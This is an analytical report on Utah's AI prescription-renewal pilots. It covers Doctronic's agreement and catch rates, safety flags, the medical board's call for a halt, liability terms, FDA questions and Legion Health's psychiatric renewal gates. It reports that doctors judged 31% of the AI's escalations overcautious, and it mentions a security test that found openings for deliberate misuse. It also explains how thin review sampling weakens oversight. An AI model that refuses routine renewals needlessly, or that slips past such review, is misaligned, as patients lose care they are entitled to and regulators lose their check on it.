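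Agreement can also be high because most requests should get the same answer. At the Mayo Clinic practices described earlier, clinicians approved 90% of requests for blood-pressure medicines, so software that approved every request would have agreed with them 90% of the time without catching any problems. A useful test of renewals has to include separate results for requests that needed a doctor or a refusal, and the pilot produced the first such figures.

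### The first five months, per 100 requests

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, as TechTarget reported. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information about the other 9%. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

Those percentages refer to different groups of patients, so they are easier to compare per 100 requests.

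| AI's decision | Doctor thought a renewal was fine | Doctor thought the case needed more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| Escalate | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

In the doctors' view, about 26 requests in 100 needed more than a routine renewal. The AI escalated 19 of them and passed the other 6.5. Its catch rate, the share of these cases that it sent to a doctor, was therefore

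19.3 ÷ (19.3 + 6.5) ≈ 75%

The screen missed one in four such cases, the same rate assumed for the invented service earlier. It also escalated 8.7 of the 74.2 requests that the doctors considered suitable, or 12%.

If the AI had recommended all 100 renewals, doctors would have agreed with about 74% of them. By holding back 28, the screen raised agreement to 91% among the rest. But 6.5 missed cases per 100 requests would matter much more once doctors stop reviewing every renewal, because most of those orders would then go straight to the pharmacy.

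Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications. The state's office described the AI's overcaution as appropriate for a new system and said it was not rushing to reduce it.

The agreement rate would be a poor guide to whether such tuning was safe. If a looser setting released half of the 8.7 overcautious escalations and a tenth of the 19.3 appropriate ones, missed cases would rise from 6.5 to 8.4 per 100 requests, and the catch rate would fall from 75% to 67%. But the doctors' agreement with the AI's recommendations would fall only from 91% to 89%, because most of the extra renewals would be suitable.

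### What the 75% leaves out

The doctors judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered, so they could ask for a missing laboratory result but could not object to a new diagnosis that the patient had left out and that nothing in the case hinted at. Such cases count as correct renewals in the table, so the true catch rate is probably below 75%. If another 5 requests in 100 had a problem that only a full health record would reveal, and the AI passed them all, the rate would fall to 63%:

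19.3 ÷ (25.8 + 5) ≈ 63%

The figure of five hidden cases is invented. The real figure cannot be estimated from the pilot's data because nobody has reported comparing a sample of renewals with the patients' full records.

However, a doctor's request for a laboratory result does not mean the prescription was dangerous, and many of those results would presumably have been normal. The 75% measures how often the AI and the doctors agreed that a case needed more attention, not the share of harmful renewals that the AI prevented.

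The doctors also worked for Doctronic, as Fierce Healthcare notes, and were reviewing decisions the AI had already made. Both facts could have made them more inclined to agree with the AI, the second through automation bias. If so, they questioned too few renewals and accepted too many escalations, and both errors would make the catch rate look better than it was.

The 28% is also somewhat uncertain. TechTarget applies the doctors' verdicts to all escalated cases, whereas Fierce Healthcare applies them to "clinical escalations". If the 28% included requests that the AI held back for other reasons, such as a problem verifying the prescription, the table overstates the screen's medical catches. With 20 clinical escalations per 100 requests, for example, the AI would have rightly escalated 13.8, and the catch rate would be 68%.

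The sample was also small, and the margin of error depends on its exact size. With 1,000 requests, about 258 would have needed more attention, and the 95% confidence interval around the catch rate would run from roughly 70% to 80%. With 200 requests, it would run from about 63% to 87%. These ranges account only for chance and not for the possibility that the patients were unusual, a concern that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy raised in its May memorandum. People who choose to renew a prescription through an AI may be younger or healthier than other patients on the same drug, or they may have lost touch with their doctor.

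### Why the company's figure is 97%

Doctronic has said publicly that its AI agrees with human doctors 97% of the time. That figure and the state's 91% come from the same reviews, but they differ because the number of doctors who looked at the disputed cases was different.

When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that either the first or the second doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The first doctor approved 91%, so the second must have approved another 6%, or two-thirds of the cases the first had queried. That fits the state's data sheet, according to which the second doctor disagreed with the request for more information "in most cases".

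This kind of second opinion can raise the agreement rate but not lower it, because it covers only the renewals the first doctor queried. If a second doctor had also reviewed the renewals the first approved, and queried 5% of them, both doctors would have supported only 86% of the AI's recommendations. The 97% figure is the share of recommendations that at least one of two doctors would accept, a generous standard for a prescription. The 91% figure is closer to what a patient would experience in an ordinary clinic, where one doctor decides.

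The higher figure would also inflate the catch rate. Under the two-doctor standard, only 3% of the AI's 72 recommendations were misses, or about 2.2 cases per 100 requests. With 19.3 appropriate escalations, that gives a catch rate of 90%. But as far as the published figures show, the second doctors had no chance to overrule the escalations. If they had overruled two-thirds of the 19.3 as well, 6.4 would remain, and the catch rate would be back at 75%.

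Two physicians with the same information reached different conclusions on most of the queried renewals. Some of the 6.5 missed cases may therefore reflect one cautious reviewer more than a mistake by the AI, and some of the approved renewals may reflect a lenient reviewer. Without an independent standard for the right decision, an agreement rate can't distinguish the AI's mistakes from differences between reviewers.

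### 2,317 requests and fewer than 600 renewals

The public radio station KUER published a longer run of data on 22 October 2026 in *Utah's AI prescription pilot mindset is more tech bro than doctor, critics say*. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained the figures, which Doctronic had reported to the state. They are the source of the totals quoted earlier from Nonalgorithmic, which show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September.

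That is at most 26%, far below the 72% the state reported in May. The AI could have become much more cautious over the summer, but the change would have to be extreme. If only 300 of the 2,317 requests came in during the period covered by the May figures, the AI would have recommended 216 renewals at the 72% rate. It would then have completed fewer than 384 (19%) of the remaining 2,017.

The two percentages more likely have different denominators. The 72% probably counts only requests that reached a clinical decision, while the 2,317 may include every request patients started. If so, 600 completed renewals would imply about 830 decisions, and at least 1,480 requests, or 64%, would have ended before a decision. If "completed" means that a doctor also approved the renewal, about 1,400 would have ended before a decision.

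A request to Doctronic can stall if the patient fails the identity check, asks for a drug that is not on the formulary, sends a photograph that the software cannot read or gives up halfway through the interview. Nonalgorithmic's account includes no breakdown of the other 1,700 or so requests, so their outcomes remain unclear. Some patients may have received a prescription from a Doctronic physician after an escalation.

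The missing breakdown of why requests ended affects how one judges the service, because the screen succeeds when it stops a request for a controlled substance but not when a request ends over a blurred label. The state should already have much of this information, since the contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires monthly counts of requests the AI accepted and denied.

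### Thirteen safety flags

The same data include 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns on which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. Disagreement by both is a stricter measure than a single physician's request for more information. If the 13 came from about 600 reviewed renewals, the rate was roughly 2.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.7%. The five-month figures suggest a similar rate, with 3% of the AI's recommendations accepted by neither physician.

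The denominator is again uncertain. Nonalgorithmic mentions the 13 flags just after describing a new review by volunteer clinicians, and it is unclear whether the flags come from that review or from Doctronic's own. If the volunteers found all 13 in a sample of 200 renewals, the rate would be 6.5%.

The 13 flagged renewals are better read as a sample of what the AI would have issued on its own than as a count of unsafe prescriptions that patients received, because a doctor had to approve every renewal in the first phase. In the third phase, when doctors review a random 5–10% of renewals, they would have seen about one of the 13 on average. The pharmacist would have been the only remaining check on the rest.

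Early in the pilot, Doctronic used a published scale of medical risk to rate the cases in which its AI and its doctors disagreed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its status update, about three months after launch, that every reported case fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". That is mildly reassuring, although the company did the rating and the update drew on only two monthly reports. The ratings also would not have reflected a danger that only a missing test result would have revealed.

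### What "no serious incidents" can establish

According to the same update, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic has since said that the pilot has produced no adverse events. Because the pilot has handled so few renewals, the lack of reported harm is limited evidence of safety.

The formula used earlier for the first 250 patients gives the highest rate of serious harm that 600 clean renewals cannot rule out:

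upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/600) ≈ 0.5%

The absence of serious harm in 600 renewals is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 200. At that rate, a service issuing 100,000 renewals a year would seriously harm 500 people. The true rate may be far lower, or close to zero, but 600 renewals are too few to show it. To bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000, Doctronic would need about 30,000 renewals without serious harm. At the pace of the first nine months, that would take more than 37 years.

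The calculation also assumes that someone notices every harm and reports it. If only some harms come to light, the limit rises in proportion.

| Share of serious harms reported | Highest rate compatible with none reported in 600 renewals |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 200 |
| Half | 1 in 100 |
| One in ten | 1 in 20 |

Some harms are likely to go unreported. Doctronic has to report only the harms it learns of, and a patient who bleeds while taking a blood thinner will go to a hospital, not back to the website. The hospital's doctors may never ask who renewed the prescription. A patient who has taken the same tablet for six years is also unlikely to blame the latest supply. Other harms take time to appear, and someone who received a 90-day supply in late September would still have been taking it in December, well after the data ended.

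The 600 renewals may also have been for fewer than 600 people. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If 300 patients accounted for all 600 renewals, the upper limit per patient would be about 1 in 100.

The main limitation is that a human doctor approved these prescriptions. The lack of recorded harm is therefore evidence about the AI and the doctor working together, but very weak evidence about what would happen without the doctor. The 13 safety flags are more useful for judging that, because they show cases in which the AI and the doctors disagreed.

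### Benefits without measurements

The state could reasonably accept some missed cases if the service kept many patients on medicines they would otherwise have stopped taking. Three months after launch, the state had no strong evidence of this, because most measures of benefit are part of the later phases. The office had received anecdotes about round-the-clock access, support for several languages and, in some cases, a more thorough medical history than patients usually give. Some pharmacists also found the service convenient when a patient needed a new authorisation.

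Pavelle bases his argument on larger numbers. He cites the estimate that non-adherence causes 125,000 deaths a year, which has the weaknesses noted earlier, and attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription. That would be 37,500 deaths, but his examples of friction include patients who cannot afford their medicine, and a cheaper renewal does not lower the price of the drug.

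The number of unfinished requests makes the benefit harder to judge. There were probably fewer patients than requests, since one person can make several. If most of the 1,700 or more patients renewed through their usual clinic, they lost a few minutes. If they went without their medication, the service did not solve the problem they came with. Phoning even a hundred of them would show which was more common.

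### Outside checks on the results

Stanford law professor Michelle Mello was concerned that there was little information about the system's performance and no plan for an independent evaluation after deployment, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from the university's Freeman Spogli Institute. The state has since begun an independent review. Ten volunteer clinicians are conducting it, and the state has not appointed an official auditor for it, according to Nonalgorithmic. The office told Reason in June that it was exploring a role for third-party auditors and a standard auditing process. In October it announced outside evaluators alongside a new group of pilots, FOX 13 reported.

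The volunteers can settle some doubts about the figures. They do not work for Doctronic, so they could show whether the company's doctors were too lenient. Reviewing renewals without seeing the AI's recommendation would also reduce automation bias. But if they read only the interview and the dispensing record, they will miss the same things as the earlier reviewers.

To measure that blind spot, the state would have to obtain full health records for a random sample of approved renewals and check how often they would change the decision. The German nursing-home study described earlier used much the same design. Utah has decided to encourage patients to share their records, which could provide the data. Two hundred records would probably be enough to detect a common problem, since a fault present in 5% of renewals would appear about ten times. Patients who agree to share may differ from those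 who refuse, so the results would be only a rough guide to the rest.

The state has also received an outside security test, which found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office replied that the pilot's guardrails make harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

### Current phase and the end of the contract

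The pilot still appears to be in its first phase. Perrone reported that Doctronic expected in July 2026 to move to fully automated renewals soon, but no account since Origo's in October describes such a change.

It is unclear how many renewals will be reviewed in the second phase. The signed terms require retrospective review of every renewal, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. The terms may have changed, or the report may have confused the second phase with the third. If 2.2% of renewals raised a serious concern, a full review of 1,000 renewals would find about 22 such cases, and a 10% sample would find about two. With so few cases, the state could hardly tell whether the AI was getting better or worse.

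Utah probably granted the one extension allowed under Doctronic's contract, which would otherwise have expired in late October 2026. In November, HealthDay reported that the state had kept the programme, and Nonalgorithmic described the service as available to patients. Without a contract in force, Doctronic's AI would have no exemption from the state's prescribing rules. Neither account mentions an extension, and the length and conditions of any extension are not publicly clear.

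Doctronic must give the state a written report on the whole deployment within 30 days of the contract's end, including any harm to users, complaints and legal action. If the contract lapsed in October, the report was due in late November 2026. If the state extended it for the full 12 months, the report is not due until late 2027.

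## The Utah medical board's request for a halt: oversight and liability

On 20 April 2026, less than four months after Utah announced the Doctronic pilot, 11 of the 14 members of the state's Medical Licensing Board, eight physicians and three physician assistants, asked the state to suspend it immediately. The board advises the state on licensing doctors, but its members learned of the pilot only after it had started. The state refused the next day.

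### The letter and the reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", because a doctor has to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and confirm that the medicine still works. It warned that patients who keep renewing without these checks may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The board wanted medical professionals to review every AI prescribing proposal before it takes effect, and offered to help the state find safe ways to use AI.

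The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), from the directors of the Division of Professional Licensing and the AI policy office, mainly argues that the pilot was already operating safely because a licensed physician approved every renewal in Phase One. It adds that several unnamed medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. It also points out that the AI must ask about side effects, interactions, allergies and effectiveness, which is much the same list as the board's.

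During Phase One, a suspension would prevent few bad renewals, because a doctor reviews every order before the pharmacy receives it, and it would cut off the data. This is a good argument against an immediate halt, but it does little to address the board's underlying objection, which concerns renewals that no doctor has assessed. Those begin in Phase Two. The directors promised that Phase Two would not start until Phase One had shown consistent safety, but the contract sets no numerical threshold for consistent safety.

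The board's position also has a weakness, because if every renewal requires a reassessment, many human renewals fall short, including those that Mayo Clinic clinicians approved with monitoring overdue. Still, a hurried clinician at such a practice can open the patient's chart when something looks odd, and the AI may not be able to.

Supporters of the pilot also argue that patients come to harm when they cannot get a renewal. Doctronic made this argument in January, although the April reply did not raise it. Medical Economics (2026) quoted the company's example of a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills, waits three weeks for an appointment and skips doses in the meantime. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its May memorandum that a safety analysis must count the harms that better access prevents, and cited waits of weeks or months for new patients in Utah.

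This is the strongest argument against a suspension, but its force depends on how many patients would otherwise have gone without their medicine, and nobody has measured that. In a *New England Journal of Medicine* commentary excerpted in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, Gerke and colleagues questioned whether the pilot addresses a clinically meaningful problem. Michelle Mello wrote in a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary, as summarised by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, that patients who no longer visit a doctor for renewals lose an opportunity for preventive care. The service may therefore leave those patients worse off, even though it helps people who would otherwise have run out of tablets.

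The board also wrote that financial motives had overridden patient safety, and the directors replied that the state had no stake in any company's success. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes medical AI, told Perrone that the resistance came mainly from doctors' economic fears. Doctors and Doctronic both have income at stake, so neither accusation helps much in deciding whether the pilot is safe.

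### What happened after the refusal

In a footnote, the directors complained that the board had bypassed Utah's open meetings law by writing its letter outside a public meeting. The board addressed this on 21 May, when the members present voted unanimously to ratify the letter and enter it into the record, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Two public members who had not signed the letter also voted for this. Both explained at the meeting why they had not signed, but the minutes omit their reasons, and they may have voted only to put the letter on record. The board also voted unanimously to hold a joint meeting with the AI office on regulating such pilots.

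Other organisations shared the board's concerns. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote to the AI office supporting a suspension. The American College of Physicians told the board that AI should support clinicians' decisions, not replace them, and that the pilot left liability questions unresolved.

Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah, proposed something more specific in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). He wanted the state to suspend the programme and redesign it to be safe and produce usable long-term information. A redesign could, for instance, have added a comparison with full health records, which the pilot still lacks.

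The pilot continued, but the board gained some influence over later ones. HealthDay reported that Nolla Health, which prescribes acne medicines, met with the board before the state approved its pilot, and that the board chose the physician who will oversee the prescription reviews.

### Who can stop a renewal, and who can stop the pilot

Responsibility for oversight is divided among several groups, and most of them can stop only one prescription at a time, if that.

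| Overseer | What it can stop | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy office | The whole pilot, or any part of it | Relies heavily on the company's monthly reports |
| Division of Professional Licensing | The work of an individual doctor or pharmacist, through their licence | The software has no licence |
| Medical Licensing Board | Nothing directly | Its role is advisory |
| Doctronic's physicians | A renewal, before the pharmacy receives it in Phase One | They work for the company, and would see only 5–10% of renewals in Phase Three |
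| Pharmacist | A single order, by refusing or escalating it | Usually has no test results or doctor's notes |
| Volunteer clinicians and outside evaluators | Nothing directly; they can report problems to the state | They see cases after the decision |

At its May meeting, the board voted to support suspending the licence of a physician on probation who had missed reports and failed an education audit. The division has an established procedure for such cases, but the closest equivalent for Doctronic's AI is cancelling the contract, which is a decision for the AI office. That office approved the pilot and must report its findings to the legislature, so it has a reason to let the experiment finish. Perrone reported that a five-member board of AI specialists oversees the programme and that none of them is a doctor.

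The licensing division also has a double role, because it signed the contract that suspends some of the rules it normally enforces. The posted copy of that contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026), limits the suspension to the rules listed in Schedule A and leaves all other federal, state and local law in force. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that in newer pilots, the division agreed not to enforce parts of the state's medical, pharmacy and telehealth laws against Expect Fitness and gave August AI similar relief.

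### When every check fails

Suppose the AI renews a blood thinner for a patient with a new stomach ulcer, no doctor or pharmacist catches the mistake, and the patient bleeds. If a doctor made the same mistake, the patient would know whom to hold responsible. In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Jaiswal and colleagues criticise the AI's lack of medical records and describe the short line of responsibility in ordinary practice: a named clinician with a licence, a board that can discipline them and an insurer that can pay.

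Nonalgorithmic argues that responsibility for an automated renewal is spread across five parties: the AI's developer, the pharmacy, the state agency, the patient who accepted the terms of service, and a contract physician who had checked only earlier requests. Each can blame another. For example, the developer can cite the physician's protocol, and the physician can reply that they never saw the request. The pharmacist received an order that looked valid, and the patient may have left something out of the interview.

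Responsibility is often shared in medicine, and courts can divide blame between a hospital, a doctor and a pharmacy. This patient would find it harder to prove what went wrong. The contract waives the usual duty to keep patient records, so the evidence may exist only in the logs that Doctronic keeps for the state, and the patient may need a legal process to get them. The state's proposals in May would not restore that duty.

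Doctronic also carries malpractice insurance for the AI. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the policy holds the system to the same standard of accountability as a physician. Insurance makes it more likely that money is available once someone is found responsible, but it does not establish who is responsible. Mello, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, said that courts had not decided whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because nobody had asked them to. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that the insurance may influence how courts and regulators eventually decide.

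### How the terms of service changed

When the AI office reviewed Doctronic's terms of service in May, it found that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same section disclaimed any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or the fees the patient had paid in the past six months, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200.

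The office objected that Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgement, the activity that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. It also asked for changes to several other clauses, including 5.2(14). In a version of the terms on a company subdomain, that clause forbids users from relying on the service without a physician's prompt review, but a note limits the rule to the free AI services. Without that exemption, a patient who accepted a fully automated renewal would break the rule by using the service as intended.

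Doctronic has since rewritten the terms, and the current version, Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, has a separate article for Utah renewals.

| Subject | Terms in May 2026 | The office's proposal | Current terms for Utah renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | Company not liable | Delete the clause | The disclaimers for the general AI chatbot no longer apply |
| Doctor–patient relationship | None | Delete the denial | Exists between the patient and a named physician |
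| Limit on damages | $200 or six months' fees | Remove for renewals | The limits of the relevant insurance |
| Disputes | Individual arbitration | No specific proposal | Individual arbitration, with a class-action waiver |

The old terms still influenced public debate months later. Nonalgorithmic's November account of the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article describes terms that deny a doctor–patient relationship, but that denial no longer applies to Utah renewals.

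The new terms weaken the five-party argument because they treat each renewal as the practice of medicine by one licensed person, a physician in Doctronic's affiliated medical group, "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal". The patient can therefore complain about that doctor, and the licensing board has authority over them. But in Phase Three the doctor would be the prescriber for hundreds or thousands of renewals and would have seen at most one in ten. It is unclear whether a court would judge the doctor by the individual decision, which the doctor did not make, or by the protocol used for all the renewals.

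The new limit on damages is far higher than $200, but the terms do not state how much the insurance covers. They limit the company's "aggregate liability", and it is unclear whether that means the total for one patient or for all patients. The difference could be large, because a software fault can affect every similar case. If the insurance covered a hypothetical $1 million and one fault injured 20 patients with claims of $200,000 each, the claims would total $4 million. If the limit applied to all patients together, the company would owe them an average of $50,000 each. The clause does not mention the individual physician's liability, so patients might be able to recover more from the doctor.

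The terms still exclude indirect and punitive damages, as far as the law permits. Disputes still go to a single private arbitrator, except for small claims, requests for a court order to change the company's conduct, and intellectual property cases. Patients can opt out of arbitration by writing to the company within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms, but few are likely to do so before anything has gone wrong. Arbitration may also leave Mello's question open for longer, since an arbitrator's decision does not set a precedent for the courts.

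Patients can still complain to the AI office, and the AI has to give them a link to do so before the renewal starts. The office can then investigate or change the pilot, but a complaint alone does not get the patient compensation.

### The unsettled federal questions

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal law. The *New England Journal of Medicine* commentary explores the legal and ethical questions this raises, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. Two of the legal questions are whether the AI is a medical device under federal law, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate, and whether federal law allows software to authorise a prescription.

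The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that Congress excluded certain software from the definition of a medical device if it makes recommendations to health professionals and they can independently review the basis for each one. Doctronic's AI somewhat resembles such software in Phase One, because a doctor reviews each decision, although the AI also deals directly with patients. In Phase Three, no professional would review most renewals. The FDA relaxed its approach to decision-support software in January 2026 but kept its oversight where software "substitutes for clinical judgment", in the words of Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026). A fully automated renewal seems to fit that description.

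In January the FDA declined to comment on the pilot and said the issue was outside its purview, according to a Politico report cited by Becker's Hospital Review. Doctronic's executives regard the AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, said the state would handle what falls under its own authority and leave the FDA to decide its own position. In July an FDA spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, which did not settle whether Doctronic needs authorisation.

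The agency came closer to the question in August, when it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA (2026) asked for comments by 19 October on how to test such devices before release and monitor them afterwards. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a scale with one axis for how independently the software acts and another for how much harm a wrong output could cause. Software for patients may need tighter controls because patients are less able than clinicians to spot an error. Doctronic's AI would rank high for independence in Phase Three, while the potential harm would vary by drug and be greatest for medicines such as apixaban.

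The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the paper is not FDA policy and that its risk chart does not determine which products are devices. But *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises companies that had considered their AI tools outside the FDA's jurisdiction to reconsider.

Doctronic's new terms imply that the named physician authorises the prescription and the AI only applies that physician's protocol. This fits the rule that only licensed professionals may prescribe, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of prescribing when the physician has never heard of the patient. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that the state had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human.

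Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told Politico that the agency might leave the matter to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or might eventually require the technology to comply with federal rules. If the FDA required compliance, Utah's contract would not protect Doctronic.

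## Legion Health and Nolla Health: psychiatric renewals and first acne prescriptions

Unlike Doctronic's contract, Utah's agreements with Legion Health and Nolla Health set a score that the AI must reach before doctors review fewer of its decisions. Legion Health, a virtual psychiatric clinic, may use AI to renew certain psychiatric medicines. Nolla Health, a New York start-up, may use it to diagnose acne and write the first prescription.

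Legion signed its agreement in mid-March 2026. *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 2 December that the company planned to launch by the end of the year, so the pilot has no results yet. If the agreement's 12 months began at signing, as Doctronic's did, Legion will need either an extension or about 500 requests a month to complete its first two phases of review. Doctronic received about 260 a month.

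### Who can use Legion's service

To renew prescriptions through Legion Health's AI service, patients must be stable, have a treatment plan with a psychiatrist and have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. Fox News' *AI chatbots refilling psych meds sparks debate* adds that a recent dose change disqualifies a patient, and that all patients must check in with a healthcare provider after a set number of renewals or a set period. The service is expected to cost about $19 a month.

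These rules keep out many patients at higher risk, but they also narrow the benefit. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy justifies the pilot by pointing to as many as 500,000 residents without adequate mental health care, but the patients who qualify already have a psychiatrist. For this reason, Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, has suggested that supporters may overstate the benefits. The service could still help other patients by freeing clinicians' time, though it would free little during the first 1,250 requests because clinicians have to review all of them.

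TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) names 13 drugs on the formulary. Eleven are antidepressants, including sertraline, fluoxetine, venlafaxine and bupropion, and the other two, buspirone and hydroxyzine, treat anxiety. The full list may be somewhat longer, since the state says its shortest renewal formulary has roughly 20 medicines.

The agreement excludes controlled substances, antipsychotics, lithium, valproate, and sedatives such as benzodiazepines. It also excludes any medicine that can't be safely renewed without new lab tests or a heart tracing (ECG). Doctronic's agreement has no such rule on tests.

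Some drugs need monitoring only in certain patients, so applying the exclusion can require judgement. Citalopram, for example, can disturb the heart's rhythm, and its US label recommends no more than 20 mg a day for people over 60. Software can enforce that limit using the patient's age and dose, but it cannot detect new heart disease, which might make an ECG necessary, unless the patient reports it.

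### Hard stops and the pharmacist

Legion's AI must pass a case to a clinician if it detects any of the following:

- suicidal thoughts or signs of self-harm
- signs of mania
- pregnancy or a related change
- severe side effects or worsening symptoms
- a mismatch in the patient's identity or prescription

A patient can also ask for a human at any time. The stop for mania is particularly relevant to this formulary because antidepressants can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder. It could help the screen identify the patient in the state's example, who was diagnosed with bipolar disorder after being prescribed an antidepressant.

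The state promises immediate escalation in its summary, but TechRepublic reports that the agreement allows 24 "business hours" for an urgent case to reach a provider's queue. That could mean one working day or three eight-hour days. If it means three days, a request sent on Friday evening might not reach the queue until late on Wednesday, and a clinician would still have to open it. A person in immediate danger needs a crisis line or an emergency department much sooner.

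The delay could also leave a patient without tablets. People who suddenly stop paroxetine or venlafaxine can develop dizziness, nausea and anxiety within days. A clinician may therefore need to authorise a short supply before finishing the review.

Pharmacists can escalate Legion's renewals too, and the company must give them a direct line to a licensed professional. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says these services obtain the original prescriber's details and can give them to a pharmacist who asks. This could help because the original prescriber may not know about the renewal. David Nau, a pharmacy professor at Ohio Northern University, raised that problem about Doctronic's service in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026).

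The pharmacist may notice things the AI missed. For instance, a new lithium prescription from another doctor could point to bipolar disorder. Nau also noted that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure, which Doctronic's AI cannot do. His example was lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but the same check would be useful for venlafaxine, which can raise blood pressure.

Other risks are much harder for a pharmacist to detect. Mohamed Jalloh, a pharmacist who opposes AI renewals of psychiatric medicines, told Drug Topics that patients may need a different treatment after a sudden, extraordinary event. A bereavement, for example, does not appear in a dispensing record, so the pharmacist would have to ask, and a patient collecting a routine renewal at a busy counter may not want to discuss it.

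### What an agreement rate above 98% can prove

A licensed clinician reviews each of Legion's first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the agreement rate must exceed 98%. The next 1,000 requests are reviewed retrospectively, and the rate must exceed 99%. Legion then moves to random monthly samples.

Since 245 out of 250 is exactly 98%, Legion needs at least 246 agreements to pass the first gate. A score of 246 is 98.4%, but the rate over thousands of requests could be higher or lower. The ends of the 95% confidence interval are the two long-run rates that satisfy

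P(246 or more agreements in 250, if the true rate is the lower end) = 0.025

P(246 or fewer agreements in 250, if the true rate is the upper end) = 0.025

The solutions are about 96% and 99.6%, so a bare pass could mean that doctors object to one decision in 25 or to fewer than one in 200.

The table shows how likely an AI is to pass each gate at various true agreement rates, assuming that requests are independent and reviewers apply the same standard throughout.

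| True agreement rate | Chance of passing the first gate | Chance of passing the second gate |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 97% | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

The second gate is much better than the first at stopping a mediocre system, but doctors in that phase review prescriptions that have already gone out. An AI with a true agreement rate of 98% has a 44% chance of reaching that phase, where it would make about 20 decisions that a doctor would question before it failed.

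Legion can have at most four disagreements in 250 to pass the first gate. Doctronic's AI would almost certainly have failed, because the 91% agreement that TechTarget reported would mean about 22 disagreements. At Doctronic's own figure of 97%, the chance of passing would be about 13%. Legion's result will therefore depend heavily on whether a doctor's request for more information counts as a disagreement, and on whether a second doctor can overrule it.

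Legion's 250 requests are a total across all its medicines, so sertraline could account for most of them and hydroxyzine for only a handful. The state originally used a total for Doctronic too, but has since amended that contract so that each medication group needs 250 prescriptions before it can advance. The amendment explains why press reports of Doctronic's first phase differed from the signed text.

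As with Doctronic, a high agreement rate can hide missed cases. If 4 of Legion's first 250 patients should not get a renewal, software that renewed every prescription would agree with the doctors on the other 246 and pass. The number could plausibly be that low because the eligibility rules should exclude many unsuitable patients before the review.

### What patients disclose about suicide

The hard stop for suicidal thoughts depends mostly on what patients say. Some will deny such thoughts out of shame or fear of being admitted to hospital. Legion's patients also have a practical reason to deny them, because a yes delays the prescription. Others may answer truthfully and become suicidal a week later. According to Fox News, Kious has warned that patients may fail to recognise side effects, answer inaccurately, or adjust their answers to get the outcome they want.

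Clinicians have long known that patients sometimes deny suicidal thoughts shortly before an attempt. It is unknown how often Legion's questions will miss someone at risk, and its agreement rate does not measure this. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 requests, 40 come from patients with suicidal thoughts. If half of those patients disclose them, the AI escalates 20 cases and renews the other 20 prescriptions. A doctor who reads the interviews behind those renewals sees only reassuring answers and will probably approve them, so all 20 count as agreements even though the screen missed half of the patients it was meant to find.

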